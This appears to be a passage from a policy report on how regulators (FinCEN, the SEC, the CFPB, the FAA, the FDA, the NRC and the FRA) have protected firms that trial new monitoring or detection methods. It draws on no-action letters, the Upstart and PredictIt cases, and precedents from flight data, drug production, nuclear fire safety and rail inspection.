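2. **The size of the failure.** If the design was sound, the regulator would have to show a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. But among its examples of a serious failure are monitoring systems that do not capture "material volumes or types of transactions". The bank would argue that it had missed a handful of customers, and an examiner might reply that it had missed a whole type.
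3. **What the bank did next.** FinCEN gives the example of an institution whose testing reveals that a type of customer is high-risk but which goes on treating it as low-risk. That programme, it says, "should not be considered reasonably designed". A bank that ignored the results of its trial could therefore lose the protection it started with.

The last of these gives banks a sensible incentive, because supervisors would be more lenient about what a bank missed before a trial than about what it ignored afterwards. U.S. Bank's main offence was of the second kind. The proposal also means that a bank should not start a trial unless it has the resources to act on the results.

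The limit applies only to actions over the programme duty, and the reporting duty is in a different part of the law. On the proposal's wording, FinCEN could still penalise a bank for failing to file particular reports, and a better detector would reveal exactly those failures. The limit also doesn't affect criminal liability, and it covers banks but not the other ten kinds of institution. Although it would have the force of law, its heading calls it an "enforcement and supervision policy", and FinCEN asked commenters whether that label was confusing.

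The proposed text for banks mentions new technology once. When the Director of FinCEN considers a major action, one factor would be how far the bank had advanced national priorities against illicit finance, including through innovative activities "producing demonstrable outputs", such as effective use of AI. A successful trial could therefore count in a bank's favour, but a failed one would produce few outputs to cite. The factor also fits awkwardly with the 2018 promise to banks that choose not to innovate. FinCEN would not penalise them for that choice, but if they got into trouble, they could lack a mitigating factor that a more innovative bank would have. The proposal reduces this disadvantage by requiring the Director to allow for a bank's size and risks.

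The table compares how the three texts treat the bank's trial.

| Event | 2018 joint statement | 2026 preamble | 2026 proposed rule text for banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank runs a trial | The trial in itself should not bring supervisory criticism | No additional risk of major action solely for using new technology, if the experiment is responsible | No specific protection |
| The trial fails | Same protection as for running it | Not mentioned | No specific protection, and probably no credit |
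| The trial reveals old misses | Action will not necessarily follow, and examiners assess the old system independently | Not mentioned | No major action over the programme duty unless the design was poor or the failure was significant or systemic |
| The bank chooses not to innovate | No penalty if its programme is effective | No particular technology required | No penalty, but possibly less credit |

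A bank that mainly fears a fine over its programme would gain more from the proposed rule, because a regulation binds the agency that issues it. The 2018 statement would still better protect a bank that mainly fears a critical examination report.

### The banking agencies' own proposals

Bank supervisors have their own enforcement powers under banking law, so a limit on FinCEN alone would not be enough. The OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA published a companion proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), on the same day as FinCEN's to align their rules with it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Proposed AML/CFT Framework* (2026), these agencies also indicate that banks would face no additional risk for responsibly adopting new technology. However, the law firm describes the protected conduct as "effective use", while FinCEN's sentence has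 only "use". If examiners adopted the narrower reading, the promise would not cover a trial that showed a new model to be ineffective.

The Federal Reserve issued its own proposal on 7 July 2026 rather than joining the April one. It said the proposal was intended to align with the other agencies' changes (Federal Reserve, 2026). The proposal would apply to 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). Like the April proposal, it would reserve major action for significant or systemic failures.

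The Federal Reserve differs from FinCEN on who reviews an action before a bank receives it. FinCEN wants supervisors to give it 30 days' notice of a significant action and to consider its views, although they would not have to follow them. Its rule would require this only where supervisors use powers that FinCEN has delegated to them, but it expected them to adopt a similar requirement for actions under their own powers. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) points out that the Federal Reserve left this requirement out. A bank under the Federal Reserve that has an awkward trial result might therefore lack the support of FinCEN, the agency most openly in favour of experiments.

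### What commenters made of it

Industry groups mostly liked the direction of the proposals but wanted them to go further. The fintech trade group FTA (2026), whose members include banks, money transmitters and brokers, welcomed FinCEN's encouragement of AI and machine learning but asked for additional changes. Crypto Council for Innovation's *Comment Letter FinCEN Anti-Money Laundering and Countering Financing of Terrorism Proposed Rule* asked FinCEN to extend the enforcement limits beyond banks and to count the adoption of innovative technology when assessing any institution's programme. There is a good case for the first request, since the preamble invites every kind of institution to experiment but the rule would limit major actions only against banks.

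Lawyers had more doubts about how examiners would apply the new standard. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally favours lighter regulation, published an analysis arguing that the focus on significant or systemic failures looks friendly to industry but arguably replaces clearer benchmarks. The Federal Reserve's proposal doesn't define the phrase, and the Federal Reserve, like FinCEN, asks whether banks need clarification. WilmerHale quotes a concern from the supervisors' side that the standard "may have unknown effects" on the Federal Reserve's ability to establish that a bank is complying. Davis Polk thought it unclear whether the changes would materially reduce banks' burdens, and warned that FinCEN's larger role in supervision could have unintended consequences under a future administration.

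The undefined standard is the most serious of these problems for a bank deciding whether to run a trial. The bank has to estimate how its regulator would treat a finding that the bank cannot yet describe, and the two could easily disagree about what counts as "significant or systemic". A few worked examples involving pilots would help more than further encouragement.

No final rule had appeared by late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described both the April and July texts as proposals. FinCEN's comment period closed on 9 June and the Federal Reserve's on 7 September. FinCEN proposes that its rule take effect 12 months after it issues the final version, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not apply until December 2027. A bank that starts a six-month parallel run before then will have to rely mainly on the 2018 statement.

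## How far can a firm rely on a promise not to enforce?

A firm that keeps to the terms of a no-action letter can usually expect the issuing agency not to take enforcement action against it while the letter is in effect. The firm has much less protection from other authorities, from private lawsuits, and from the same agency under new leaders.

### How a no-action request works

The SEC has issued no-action letters for longer than any other US agency, so its procedure is a good model. For example, a stockbroker that must watch its customers' trading for signs of market manipulation might want to move a tenth of its accounts to a new machine-learning detector for six months and switch off the old detector for those accounts.

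The broker's lawyers first write to the SEC's staff, explaining which accounts will move, how the new detector works, who will review its alerts and when the trial will end. The staff answer questions about particular situations, so the broker cannot ask for protection covering whatever it might test later.

The lawyers then identify the legal question, which here is whether the broker would still supervise its business reasonably. The SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* encourages applicants to research the law first and include the results. The broker therefore has to explain in writing why its plan might be unlawful.

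According to the SEC's *No-Action Letters*, when the staff grant a request, their letter usually describes the facts and discusses the law. The staff can also refuse, or reply with an interpretation of the rule. A favourable reply holds only for the facts in the request and any conditions the staff add. If a broker proposed a trial that moved a tenth of its accounts but then moved a fifth, the letter would no longer cover the trial.

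The SEC then publishes the request and the reply under a rule titled *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*. An applicant can ask to delay publication for up to 120 days after the reply, but the broker's trial lasts longer than that. Publication helps other brokers see how the staff reason, but it could also alert manipulators that an untried detector is monitoring some accounts.

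Finally, the staff can withdraw a letter or let it expire. In 2017 they gave brokers temporary relief so that clients affected by new European rules could pay separately for investment research. Without this relief, the brokers might have had to register as investment advisers. The staff extended it once, then announced in July 2022 that it would end in July 2023.

This procedure can protect the broker from enforcement for running its trial, and perhaps for the trial's failure, because the broker can describe both in advance. It is poorly suited to protecting the broker from enforcement over what the trial finds. The broker cannot describe manipulation it has not yet discovered, and the staff are unlikely to excuse manipulation before they know what it involved.

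### Who can still act

A letter limits only the people who make the promise, and sometimes not even their superiors.

| Who could still act | Why the letter does not stop them |
|---|---|
| The agency's leaders | Staff promise only what they themselves will recommend |
| Other federal agencies | Each has its own powers, as FinCEN and the banking agencies do over the same bank |
| State authorities | They enforce state law, and can enforce some federal laws too |
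| Criminal prosecutors | The Department of Justice decides whom to prosecute |
| Private plaintiffs | An agency cannot give up someone else's claim |
| A later administration | New leaders can withdraw the letter and may pursue what the firm did under it |

An agency's leaders have a strong reason to honour their staff's letters, because firms would otherwise stop asking for them. A later administration has less reason to protect its predecessor's reputation, and it may still have time to act. FinCEN, for example, can generally impose a civil penalty up to six years after a transaction, which is longer than a presidential term. A bank that runs a trial under one administration could therefore be fined under the next for what the trial revealed.

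### What US courts will enforce

Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. Courts can set the presumption aside if a statute limits the agency's discretion, or if the agency has in effect abandoned its duties.

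An agency's discretion over enforcement helps a firm with a no-action letter, because a competitor or customer who thinks the agency too lenient usually cannot overturn the letter in court. But the same discretion allows the agency to start enforcing again.

The firm might then argue estoppel, a doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. This almost never works against the US government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder asked a navy employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The answer was out of date, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that a mistaken official could not authorise payments that Congress had not. The Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that came before it, though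 it declined to rule out estoppel in all cases.

A firm has a better argument if the government tries to punish it for following official advice. *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973) concerned a company prosecuted for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The company said the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had led it to believe it did not need one, and the Supreme Court held that it should have been allowed to present that defence. A no-action letter would be weaker support for this argument, because staff usually avoid saying that the conduct is lawful.

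### Challenging a withdrawal: the PredictIt case

*Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* gave firms a new argument in 2023. The case concerned PredictIt, an online market in which people trade on the outcomes of political events. In 2014, staff of the Commission, which regulates futures markets, issued a no-action letter that effectively let PredictIt operate without registering.

In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter. They wrote that the university behind the market had not complied with its terms, but did not say which ones (Fifth Circuit, 2023). They also directed that all remaining positions be closed by 15 February 2023. Traders, academics and others connected with the market sued. In March 2023, after the appeal court had heard the case, the staff issued a new letter withdrawing the August 2022 decision, according to the law firm Willkie.

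The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the plaintiffs by two votes to one. The majority, in an opinion by Judge Duncan (2023), held that the no-action letter was a "license" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions (Law360, *5th Circ. Ruling Will Spur Challenges To No-Action Letters*). Courts could therefore review its withdrawal. The majority found the withdrawal probably arbitrary because the staff had barely explained it, and ordered a preliminary injunction.

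The decision protects a firm from an unexplained withdrawal, but it doesn't entitle the firm to keep its letter. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* notes that the court rejected the staff's explanation because it came after the withdrawal. It adds that a new decision by the full commission would presumably not meet the same objection. An agency that gives proper reasons when it withdraws a letter would also be in a much stronger position.

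Other courts may not follow *Clarke*. 600 Camp's *Action About No-Action* (2023) reports that the concurring judge admitted the plaintiffs' theory conflicted with decisions elsewhere and knew of no other federal appeal court that had accepted it. Even in the Fifth Circuit, a bank would struggle to rely on *Clarke* if supervisors withdrew their 2018 joint statement on pilots, because that statement does not give any particular bank permission to do anything.

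### Legitimate expectations in the UK and EU

English courts are more willing to hold public bodies to their promises. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can require a public body to consult people before breaking a promise to them, and occasionally to keep the promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman that she could live in a particular home for life, then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that closing the home would be an abuse of power, because no overriding public interest justified breaking the promise. The authority had made its promise to only a few people, and keeping it would mainly cost money.

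A regulator's promise must be very clear to have this effect. In *MFK Underwriting* (1989), investors had asked the Inland Revenue informally how it would tax certain bonds. The court ruled against them, holding that anyone who relies on such an answer must have disclosed everything relevant, and that the answer must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The ICO's promise that enforcement "will not immediately follow" an inadvertent breach would probably not pass this test as a promise of immunity. A participant would have a better case if the ICO broke its promise to talk to the participant before acting.

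EU law also protects legitimate expectations, but only when an authorised body has given precise, unconditional and consistent assurances that comply with the law. In *Schenker* (2013), a group of freight companies relied on legal advice and on an Austrian court's ruling that their cartel was too minor to prohibit. The EU's Court of Justice held that neither would protect them from a fine if they had broken EU competition law. A firm in the EU therefore needs an assurance from an authority with power over the law in question.

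### The Upstart letters

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer-lending laws, issued its first no-action letter in 2017. The letter went to Upstart, which runs a platform that banks use to decide on personal loans. Upstart's machine-learning model considered applicants' education and employment history as well as traditional measures such as credit scores.

Upstart did not know how much testing would satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Its legal risk came from disparate impact, the principle that a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

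The 2017 letter gave Upstart little it could enforce. D'Angelo (2017), the CFPB official who signed it, wrote that staff had "no present intention" to recommend action under the Act over the model as Upstart had described it. The letter was to last three years, but staff could revoke it at any time and for any reason, and it did not bind the CFPB itself. If Upstart broke the letter's conditions or had misstated the facts, staff could recommend action over past conduct.

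In return, Upstart sent the CFPB information about the model every quarter. In its application to renew the letter, Upstart (2020) reported that the model had approved 44% more applicants in 2019 than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 4.79 percentage points lower. Upstart had built the traditional model itself to approximate what other lenders used, so the size of the improvement depends on how accurate that approximation was.

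The CFPB issued Upstart a new three-year letter in November 2020. A revised policy had replaced the staff's recommendation with a commitment from the agency itself. The new letter also covered unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020). Upstart had to do more in exchange. The required tests included checking the model's accuracy for different groups and looking for less discriminatory alternatives, according to Mondaq's *CFPB issues no-action letter to lending platform’s AI-driven underwriting model*. Upstart also had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes.

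Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in the six years before the renewal, or about one every eight months. On 13 April 2022 it told the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart responded by applying to shorten the letter's term to end on 30 May. Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022) recounts that Upstart wanted to respond quickly to volatile credit markets. The CFPB treated the application as a request to terminate the letter and terminated it on 8 June.

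Upstart gave up the protection because keeping it meant waiting for approval before improving the model, not because the CFPB had broken its promise. A firm testing a new detector could easily face the same choice, since engineers are likely to retrain and adjust it throughout a trial. A letter that covers only the version in the application would either slow them down or stop applying once they changed the detector.

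The letters also left open the original legal question of whether the model complied with the Act. The CFPB wrote in its termination order that it had not done the analysis needed to decide this, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). By then Upstart had operated under the two letters for nearly five years.

The letters also did not protect Upstart from outside scrutiny. After nonprofit groups objected to its use of educational data, the company agreed to appoint an independent monitor. According to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), the monitor found "statistically and practically significant" differences in approval rates for Black applicants. The monitor and Upstart eventually reached an impasse over how to assess whether the model was lawful.

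### Three policies in nine years

The CFPB's policy on no-action letters changed even more often than Upstart's letters did. The agency adopted a first version in February 2016 and a broader one in September 2019. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB scraps no-action letter and compliance assistance sandbox programs* (2022) reports that in May 2022, under a new director, the agency called the programme ineffective and complained that some firms had publicly claimed benefits it had not given them. The policy ended that September because, according to the CFPB's *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022), it had failed to encourage innovation that benefited consumers and had not been transparent enough.

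The CFPB introduced a third version on 10 January 2025, with much stricter conditions. Under this version, the CFPB would invite an applicant's competitors to apply for the same relief, forbid recipients to advertise their letters, and open applications to public comment for 60 days. It would also automatically rescind a letter if the recipient materially changed its product without approval, a rule that would have worsened Upstart's difficulty.

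The policy appeared days before a change of president, and Husch Blackwell's *CFPB reboots policy statements for no-action letters and compliance assistance sandbox approvals* (2025) warned that the new leadership could rescind it immediately. The CFPB withdrew it four months later, on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The agency argued that firms' reliance on these documents did not justify keeping them, partly because firms understood that guidance was generally not binding. It added that it would not prioritise enforcement against firms that departed from the withdrawn guidance, which helps firms that the guidance had burdened but not those that wanted a no-action letter.

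The CFPB has not announced a replacement, and firms may now feel less need for one. The agency conducted no on-site examinations in 2025, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency also removed the provisions supporting disparate-impact liability from its equal-credit rules, effective 21 July. This reduced Upstart's original legal risk more than either letter had, and it applies to every lender. A future CFPB could restore the provisions, but only through another rulemaking. State authorities can still apply their own discrimination laws.

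### FinCEN's study of no-action letters

The bank in the running example might prefer a letter about its own trial to a statement addressed to every bank. On 28 June 2021 FinCEN delivered the study of such letters that Congress had ordered. FinCEN concluded that a no-action letter process would be "a useful complement" to its existing guidance and relief, and that it should "plan towards" a rule creating one, but it gave no timetable, according to Reg Report's *FinCEN, writing lawmakers, says it should plan towards a no-action letter process* (2021).

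The main difficulty is that other regulators oversee the same banks as FinCEN. FinCEN thought the process would work best if its letters covered only its own enforcement powers, so a letter would not stop a banking supervisor from criticising the same trial. A letter covering all of them would be more useful to the bank, but all the regulators would have to agree on it.

In June 2022, FinCEN asked the public about the jurisdictional limits of no-action letters, how it might revoke them and whether it should keep requests confidential. Confidentiality would matter to a bank whose request described weaknesses in its monitoring. FinCEN has not since proposed a rule on the letters. A bank can still ask it to interpret a rule or grant exceptive relief, but neither is designed to promise leniency for problems a trial might reveal.

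### What makes a promise more dependable

A firm can rely more on a promise from people with authority over the whole agency. The CFPB moved from a staff recommendation in 2017 to a commitment from the agency in 2020, and its 2025 policy required the director's signature. But a director can bind only one agency, so a bank would gain more from a promise signed by all its regulators.

The legal form of the promise matters even more. Alongside its no-action letters, the CFPB used to run a sandbox. Its approvals relied on safe harbours in three consumer-finance laws, two on lending and one on electronic payments. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, protects a lender that acts in good faith on an official approval, even if the CFPB later withdraws the approval or a court finds it invalid. Because this protection is statutory, it also covers lawsuits by private plaintiffs, which a no-action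 letter does not. An agency without such a statute can sometimes write its promise into a regulation, as US aviation regulators did for airlines' flight data.

A fixed term discourages the regulator from casually withdrawing its promise and gives the firm a date to plan around. The term should be long enough to cover the trial and any changes to the detector during it. Notice before withdrawal matters especially if the firm has switched off its old detector and would need time to restore it. Under its 2025 policy, the CFPB could warn a firm and allow it six months to wind down, but it did not promise to do either.

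A firm running a detection trial most needs protection for what it did while the promise was in force. Under the 2025 policy, once the CFPB ended a letter, it would not penalise conduct the letter had covered unless the firm's failure to comply in good faith had harmed consumers or the CFPB had granted the letter unlawfully. Without a similar clause, FinCEN could still penalise a bank years after its two-year letter expired for old misses recorded in the bank's own test results.

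## How have other safety regulators protected trials of new monitoring?

US regulators in four industries have given assurances to firms trying new ways of finding problems. Airlines are covered by a regulation, drug makers by non-binding guidance, nuclear plants by a policy of enforcement discretion and railways by waivers.

### Flight data from ordinary flights

Airliners carry a crash-resistant recorder that investigators read after an accident. Flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) is the routine analysis of similar data from flights on which nothing went wrong. *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the method. A second recorder, easier to reach than the crash-resistant one, stores up to several hundred kinds of measurement. Software checks each flight against 40 to 80 limits, such as a maximum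 rate of descent before landing, and a team made up mostly of pilots investigates when a plane exceeds one. One airline learned this way that its planes were descending too steeply towards a particular runway. It traced the problem to the height at which air traffic control was bringing them in, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed the approach.

British Airways began analysing flight data in 1962. By December 1997 about 33 foreign airlines had a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme or a similar one, compared with four in the United States. When GAO interviewed the ten largest US passenger airlines and their pilots' unions, all feared that the FAA would use the data to punish them. They also feared that journalists could obtain the data under freedom of information law and that claimants could demand it in lawsuits. Pilots also worried that their managers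 would use it to discipline them.

The fear of punishment was reasonable, because the data can reveal unnoticed violations. For example, pilots have to report flying too fast with the wing flaps extended, but they can miss it when it happens briefly during a busy landing. FOQA data showed that planes exceeded the manufacturer's recommended speeds more often than anyone had realised, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000).

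The FAA first promised protection in a comfort letter in February 1995. Its Administrator told the main pilots' union and the airlines' trade association that the FAA "will not use information collected by a carrier in an FOQA program" to take enforcement action against the carrier or its employees. The letter did not cover information from other sources, including the measurements that the law requires the crash-resistant recorder to capture. That July, the FAA began a three-year, $5.5 million demonstration project and bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of United, US Airways and Continental.

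Airlines asked in December 1995 for a regulation to replace the letter, but the FAA took almost six years to issue one. The main disagreement was about exceptions. The FAA's lawyers thought the agency had no authority to promise to ignore data showing a plane to be unsafe or a pilot unqualified. The FAA's *Policy on the Use for Enforcement Purposes of Information* (1998) reserved the agency's right to act "in egregious cases", an exception that was not in the 1995 letter. The FAA's 2000 proposal would have ruled out fines and fixed-term suspensions but allowed the agency to use the data to ground an unsafe plane or revoke an unqualified pilot's licence. Most commenters, including the main airline and pilot associations, objected strongly to this. A law passed in April 2000 supported their position, because it told the FAA to propose protection for everything except criminal or deliberate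 acts.

The FAA gave way in the final rule, 14 CFR 13.401, which took effect on 30 November 2001. Under this rule, the agency will not use an operator's FOQA data in an enforcement action against the operator or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". To qualify, an airline needs an FAA-approved plan that sets out

- what data it will collect and how it will analyse it,
- how it will correct any dangers it finds,
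- how it will give the FAA summary data, and
- how it will tell the FAA about its corrections.

The FAA can withdraw its approval of an airline's monitoring programme if the airline fails to correct a danger or a continuing pattern of violations. The airline then loses protection only for data it collects after the withdrawal, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). Bank supervisors have made no comparable promise to banks.

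The rule protects the data but does not excuse violations. If an airline's summary data show repeated steep descents at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and act on what they see. The agency said in 2001 that it fully expected to direct its inspections this way. The rule also does not cover private lawsuits, though Congress had already partly addressed disclosure in 1996 by letting the FAA withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public.

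The number of US programmes has grown steadily under all three forms of promise:

| Date | US programmes | Protection in force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 4 | 1995 letter |
| July 2000 | 9 | 1998 policy |
| October 2001 | 12 | 1998 policy, with the rule a month away |
| January 2011 | 33 of 94 airlines | 2001 rule |
| January 2026 | 57 | 2001 rule |

The last figure comes from the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It is not strictly comparable with the others because the FAA now counts a wider range of operators, according to its *Supporting Statement A*.

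Airlines started about two programmes a year between 1997 and 2001 and only slightly more than two a year over the next nine years, so the rule did not produce a visible surge. It may still have mattered, because airlines and pilots had said they would leave the programme if the FAA did not put its promise into a regulation. Some early participants had probably joined expecting it to do so. Larger airlines joined first. Fleet sizes listed in the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) imply that the 33 airlines with programmes operated about three-quarters of the 94 airlines' planes, although not every plane had the equipment.

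Cost explains much of this pattern. An FAA contractor estimated in 1997 that FOQA would save an airline with 50 equipped planes $892,000 a year after costs, mostly through lower spending on engines and fuel. An airline with 15 would save only $11,800. In 2011, just three of the 38 airlines with 15 or fewer planes had a programme. When the FAA asked airlines why they had not joined, the most common answers were that they were too small or short of resources (17), that it cost too much (14) and that their planes were too old or poorly equipped (14). None mentioned enforcement, which could mean that the rule had removed their fear of it, but the airlines were replying to the agency responsible for enforcement. GAO found in 2010 that both concerns about sanctions and the cost of equipment were still keeping some carriers out of voluntary safety programmes.

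The FAA was also pressing airlines to join. In 2009 it issued a "Call to Action" on airline safety, and 93% of US carriers promised in writing to adopt specific practices, including FOQA (AeroSafety World, 2009). The FAA's *ASAP & FOQA Implementation Plan* (2011) credits this campaign with an increase in applications. It also attributes growing interest to an international standard that requires airlines to monitor flight data. Some of the increase between 2001 and 2011 would therefore probably have happened without the rule.

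The evidence on safety consists mostly of individual improvements. One airline in the demonstration project put more emphasis on visual landings in its training, and its pilots then performed them measurably better. But the contractor's estimate of savings from fewer accidents was based on a hypothetical 1% reduction. The FAA also seems to have given up little by narrowing its exceptions. It said that nothing found during the project would have justified even the remedial action it had wanted to keep available.

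### Experimental sensors on drug production lines

Drug makers have traditionally checked quality by sending samples from each batch to a laboratory. Process analytical technology moves some of this checking onto the production line. For example, a probe in a mixer can use infrared light to check whether the active ingredient has spread evenly through the powder.

A company that fits such a probe to an existing line has much the same worry as the bank in the running example. The probe might take thousands of readings where the laboratory tested a few dozen tablets, and some might show uneven patches. Although every batch passed the tests that the company's licence required, an inspector from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who saw the readings could ask why the company had sold the tablets.

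The FDA addressed this worry in its guidance, FDA's *PAT* (2004), which encourages companies to adopt the technology voluntarily. The guidance classes data from an experimental sensor as research data. The FDA does not intend to inspect such data when a company collects them on an existing product to test whether the sensor is suitable. On routine visits, inspectors will judge the production line by current standards, such as the results of the approved laboratory tests.

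There are two exceptions. The FDA may look at research data in exceptional situations, similar to those in which it asks for a company's internal audits, and it will inspect as usual any data the company uses to validate its process or support an application to the FDA. The FDA also expects the company to evaluate scientifically whether any trend the sensor reveals affects the quality of the drug.

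The FDA's promise is clearer than the one US bank supervisors made in 2018, because FDA inspectors will not normally ask to see a trial's findings, while bank examiners may read them. But the two promises are about equally weak legally, since the FDA labels its guidance as nonbinding recommendations.

It is hard to tell how much difference the guidance made. A company can use the protection without applying for it, so there is no list of participants like the FAA's. After 2004, companies also gained a commercial reason to install on-line sensors, whatever inspectors do with the data. American Pharmaceutical Review describes how a later international guideline introduced the "design space", a range of conditions within which a manufacturer can adjust its process without seeking new approval. On-line sensors can help a company establish that range.

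### Fire safety at nuclear plants

The nuclear case concerns a new method of analysis rather than a new instrument. The older US fire rules for nuclear plants set fixed requirements, such as a minimum distance between the cables of two safety systems so that one fire cannot disable both. In June 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let plants follow a standard called NFPA 805 instead. Under it, a plant estimates how likely different fires are and what each would damage, then concentrates its protection where the risk is greatest.

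To switch, a plant had to re-examine its old fire analysis and trace what a fire in each area could reach. The review was likely to uncover violations of the old rules, perhaps dating back to when the plant opened. Because switching was voluntary, a plant that feared penalties could avoid the review by not switching.

The NRC therefore offered enforcement discretion, which its overview of the rule calls "an incentive for licensees to voluntarily transition" (NRC). The version in the NRC's *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues* (2011) promises that the agency will normally take no action over a violation if

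1. the plant found it through its voluntary move to the new standard, or would probably have done so had the NRC not found it first,
2. the plant has corrected it, or will do so once the move is complete, and has taken prompt measures to limit the risk in the meantime,
3. the plant's routine checks were unlikely to have found it earlier, and
4. it was not wilful.

The NRC may still act on violations of high safety significance, and it will normally penalise a plant separately for failing to make a required report. The third condition particularly suits a detection trial because it protects a plant that finds something only a new method could reveal, but not one that had neglected its ordinary inspections.

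A second part of the policy covered violations that a plant already knew about. If the new standard offered a reasonable way to resolve such a violation, the plant could wait to do so until it had switched to that standard. The plant had to have temporary measures in place and declare by the end of 2005 that it intended to switch. The violation could not be wilful or in the most serious category.

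The NRC first gave plants two years to apply for the licence change they needed, with protection continuing while it reviewed the application. It then revised the policy four times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | Plants get until 31 December 2005 to declare their intention and have known violations covered |
| April 2006 | Two years to apply become three |
| September 2008 | Plants making substantial progress can get more time, until six months after the NRC approves the second of two pilot plants |
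| July 2011 | Each plant gets its own date, in stages up to July 2014 |

The work proved harder than the NRC had expected. In NRC (2008), the agency said that plants were short of time, money and people able to do fire risk assessments. The industry's trade association added that the deadline was forcing plants to do parts of the work before the pilot plants, Oconee and Shearon Harris, had shown how. The NRC had originally expected about 16 applications in 2007. Repeated extensions then bunched the applications together, and by 2011 the agency expected about 23 at the end of June. It spread them out instead, with about seven due by July 2011, ten more by July 2012, another ten by July 2013 and the rest a year later.

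These figures show that many plants wanted to switch, but not that the promise of discretion was the reason. The new standard itself appealed to plants with old violations, because they might resolve some by showing that the risk was small instead of rebuilding. The discretion and the new standard also arrived on the same day, so the timing of plants' decisions cannot separate their effects.

Under the extensions, a plant that knew of a violation in December 2005 could still be relying on temporary measures when it applied in July 2014, more than eight years later, and until the review ended. The NRC argued that this would not significantly affect fire safety because plants have several layers of fire protection and most violations affected only one. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the plants' design rather than on measurements of fire risk during those years.

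The policy also gave plants a reason to join and then move slowly, because a declaration of intent was enough to start the protection. A plant that later changed its mind would not face enforcement action over anything it had already corrected. The NRC gradually tightened the terms. From 2008, a plant asking for more time had to report its progress and keep a list of its violations for inspectors to audit. From 2011, a plant that missed its deadline lost its protection but could regain it by submitting an acceptable application and justifying the delay. Dale Klein, then the NRC's chairman, supported the 2008 extension partly because it encouraged plants to keep finding and correcting deficiencies, according to the votes on the NRC's *Request for an Extension of Discretion for the Interim Enforcement Policy*.

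### Automated track inspection

US railways must inspect their track by eye, twice a week on many main lines, either on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough for the inspector to see the track properly. Automated track inspection uses lasers and cameras mounted on a train to measure the track's geometry, such as whether the rails are level and the right distance apart.

Railways do not need permission to use automated inspections. In a dispute about track inspection, the Fifth Circuit, the appeal court that decided the PredictIt case, noted that the regulation leaves them "free to supplement" visual inspections with automated ones. They do need a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to reduce the visual inspections in return. Their main concern was therefore having to pay for both methods indefinitely, rather than being penalised for what the new one might find. The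 railways also argued that fewer routine patrols would free inspectors to concentrate on switches, rail joints and places where tracks cross, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*.

The FRA's waivers let a railway inspect track by eye less often on particular routes for a limited time. The railway still had to keep its track safe and repair any defects that either method found. BNSF, one of the largest US freight railways, held a waiver that was due to expire on 19 January 2026.

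The published evidence on safety is favourable but comes largely from the railways. FreightWaves reports that their pilot programmes significantly lowered the rate of track defects by combining frequent automated inspections with fewer visual ones. BNSF told the FRA that defect rates had shown "substantial improvements" on all three territories its waiver covered, compared with the period before it (PolicyRisk summarises the petition). This before-and-after comparison cannot show that reducing visual inspections was harmless, because the railways also ran automated inspections more often, which may account for the whole improvement. They could have done that without a waiver. The new method is also best at finding geometry defects, and a lower rate of those would not show whether other defects, such as loose bolts or blocked drains, were going unnoticed for longer.

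The union representing track workers objected on similar grounds, arguing that automated systems cannot detect many of the faults that inspectors look for and should add to visual inspections instead of replacing them. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because the union's members stood to lose work and the railways stood to save money.

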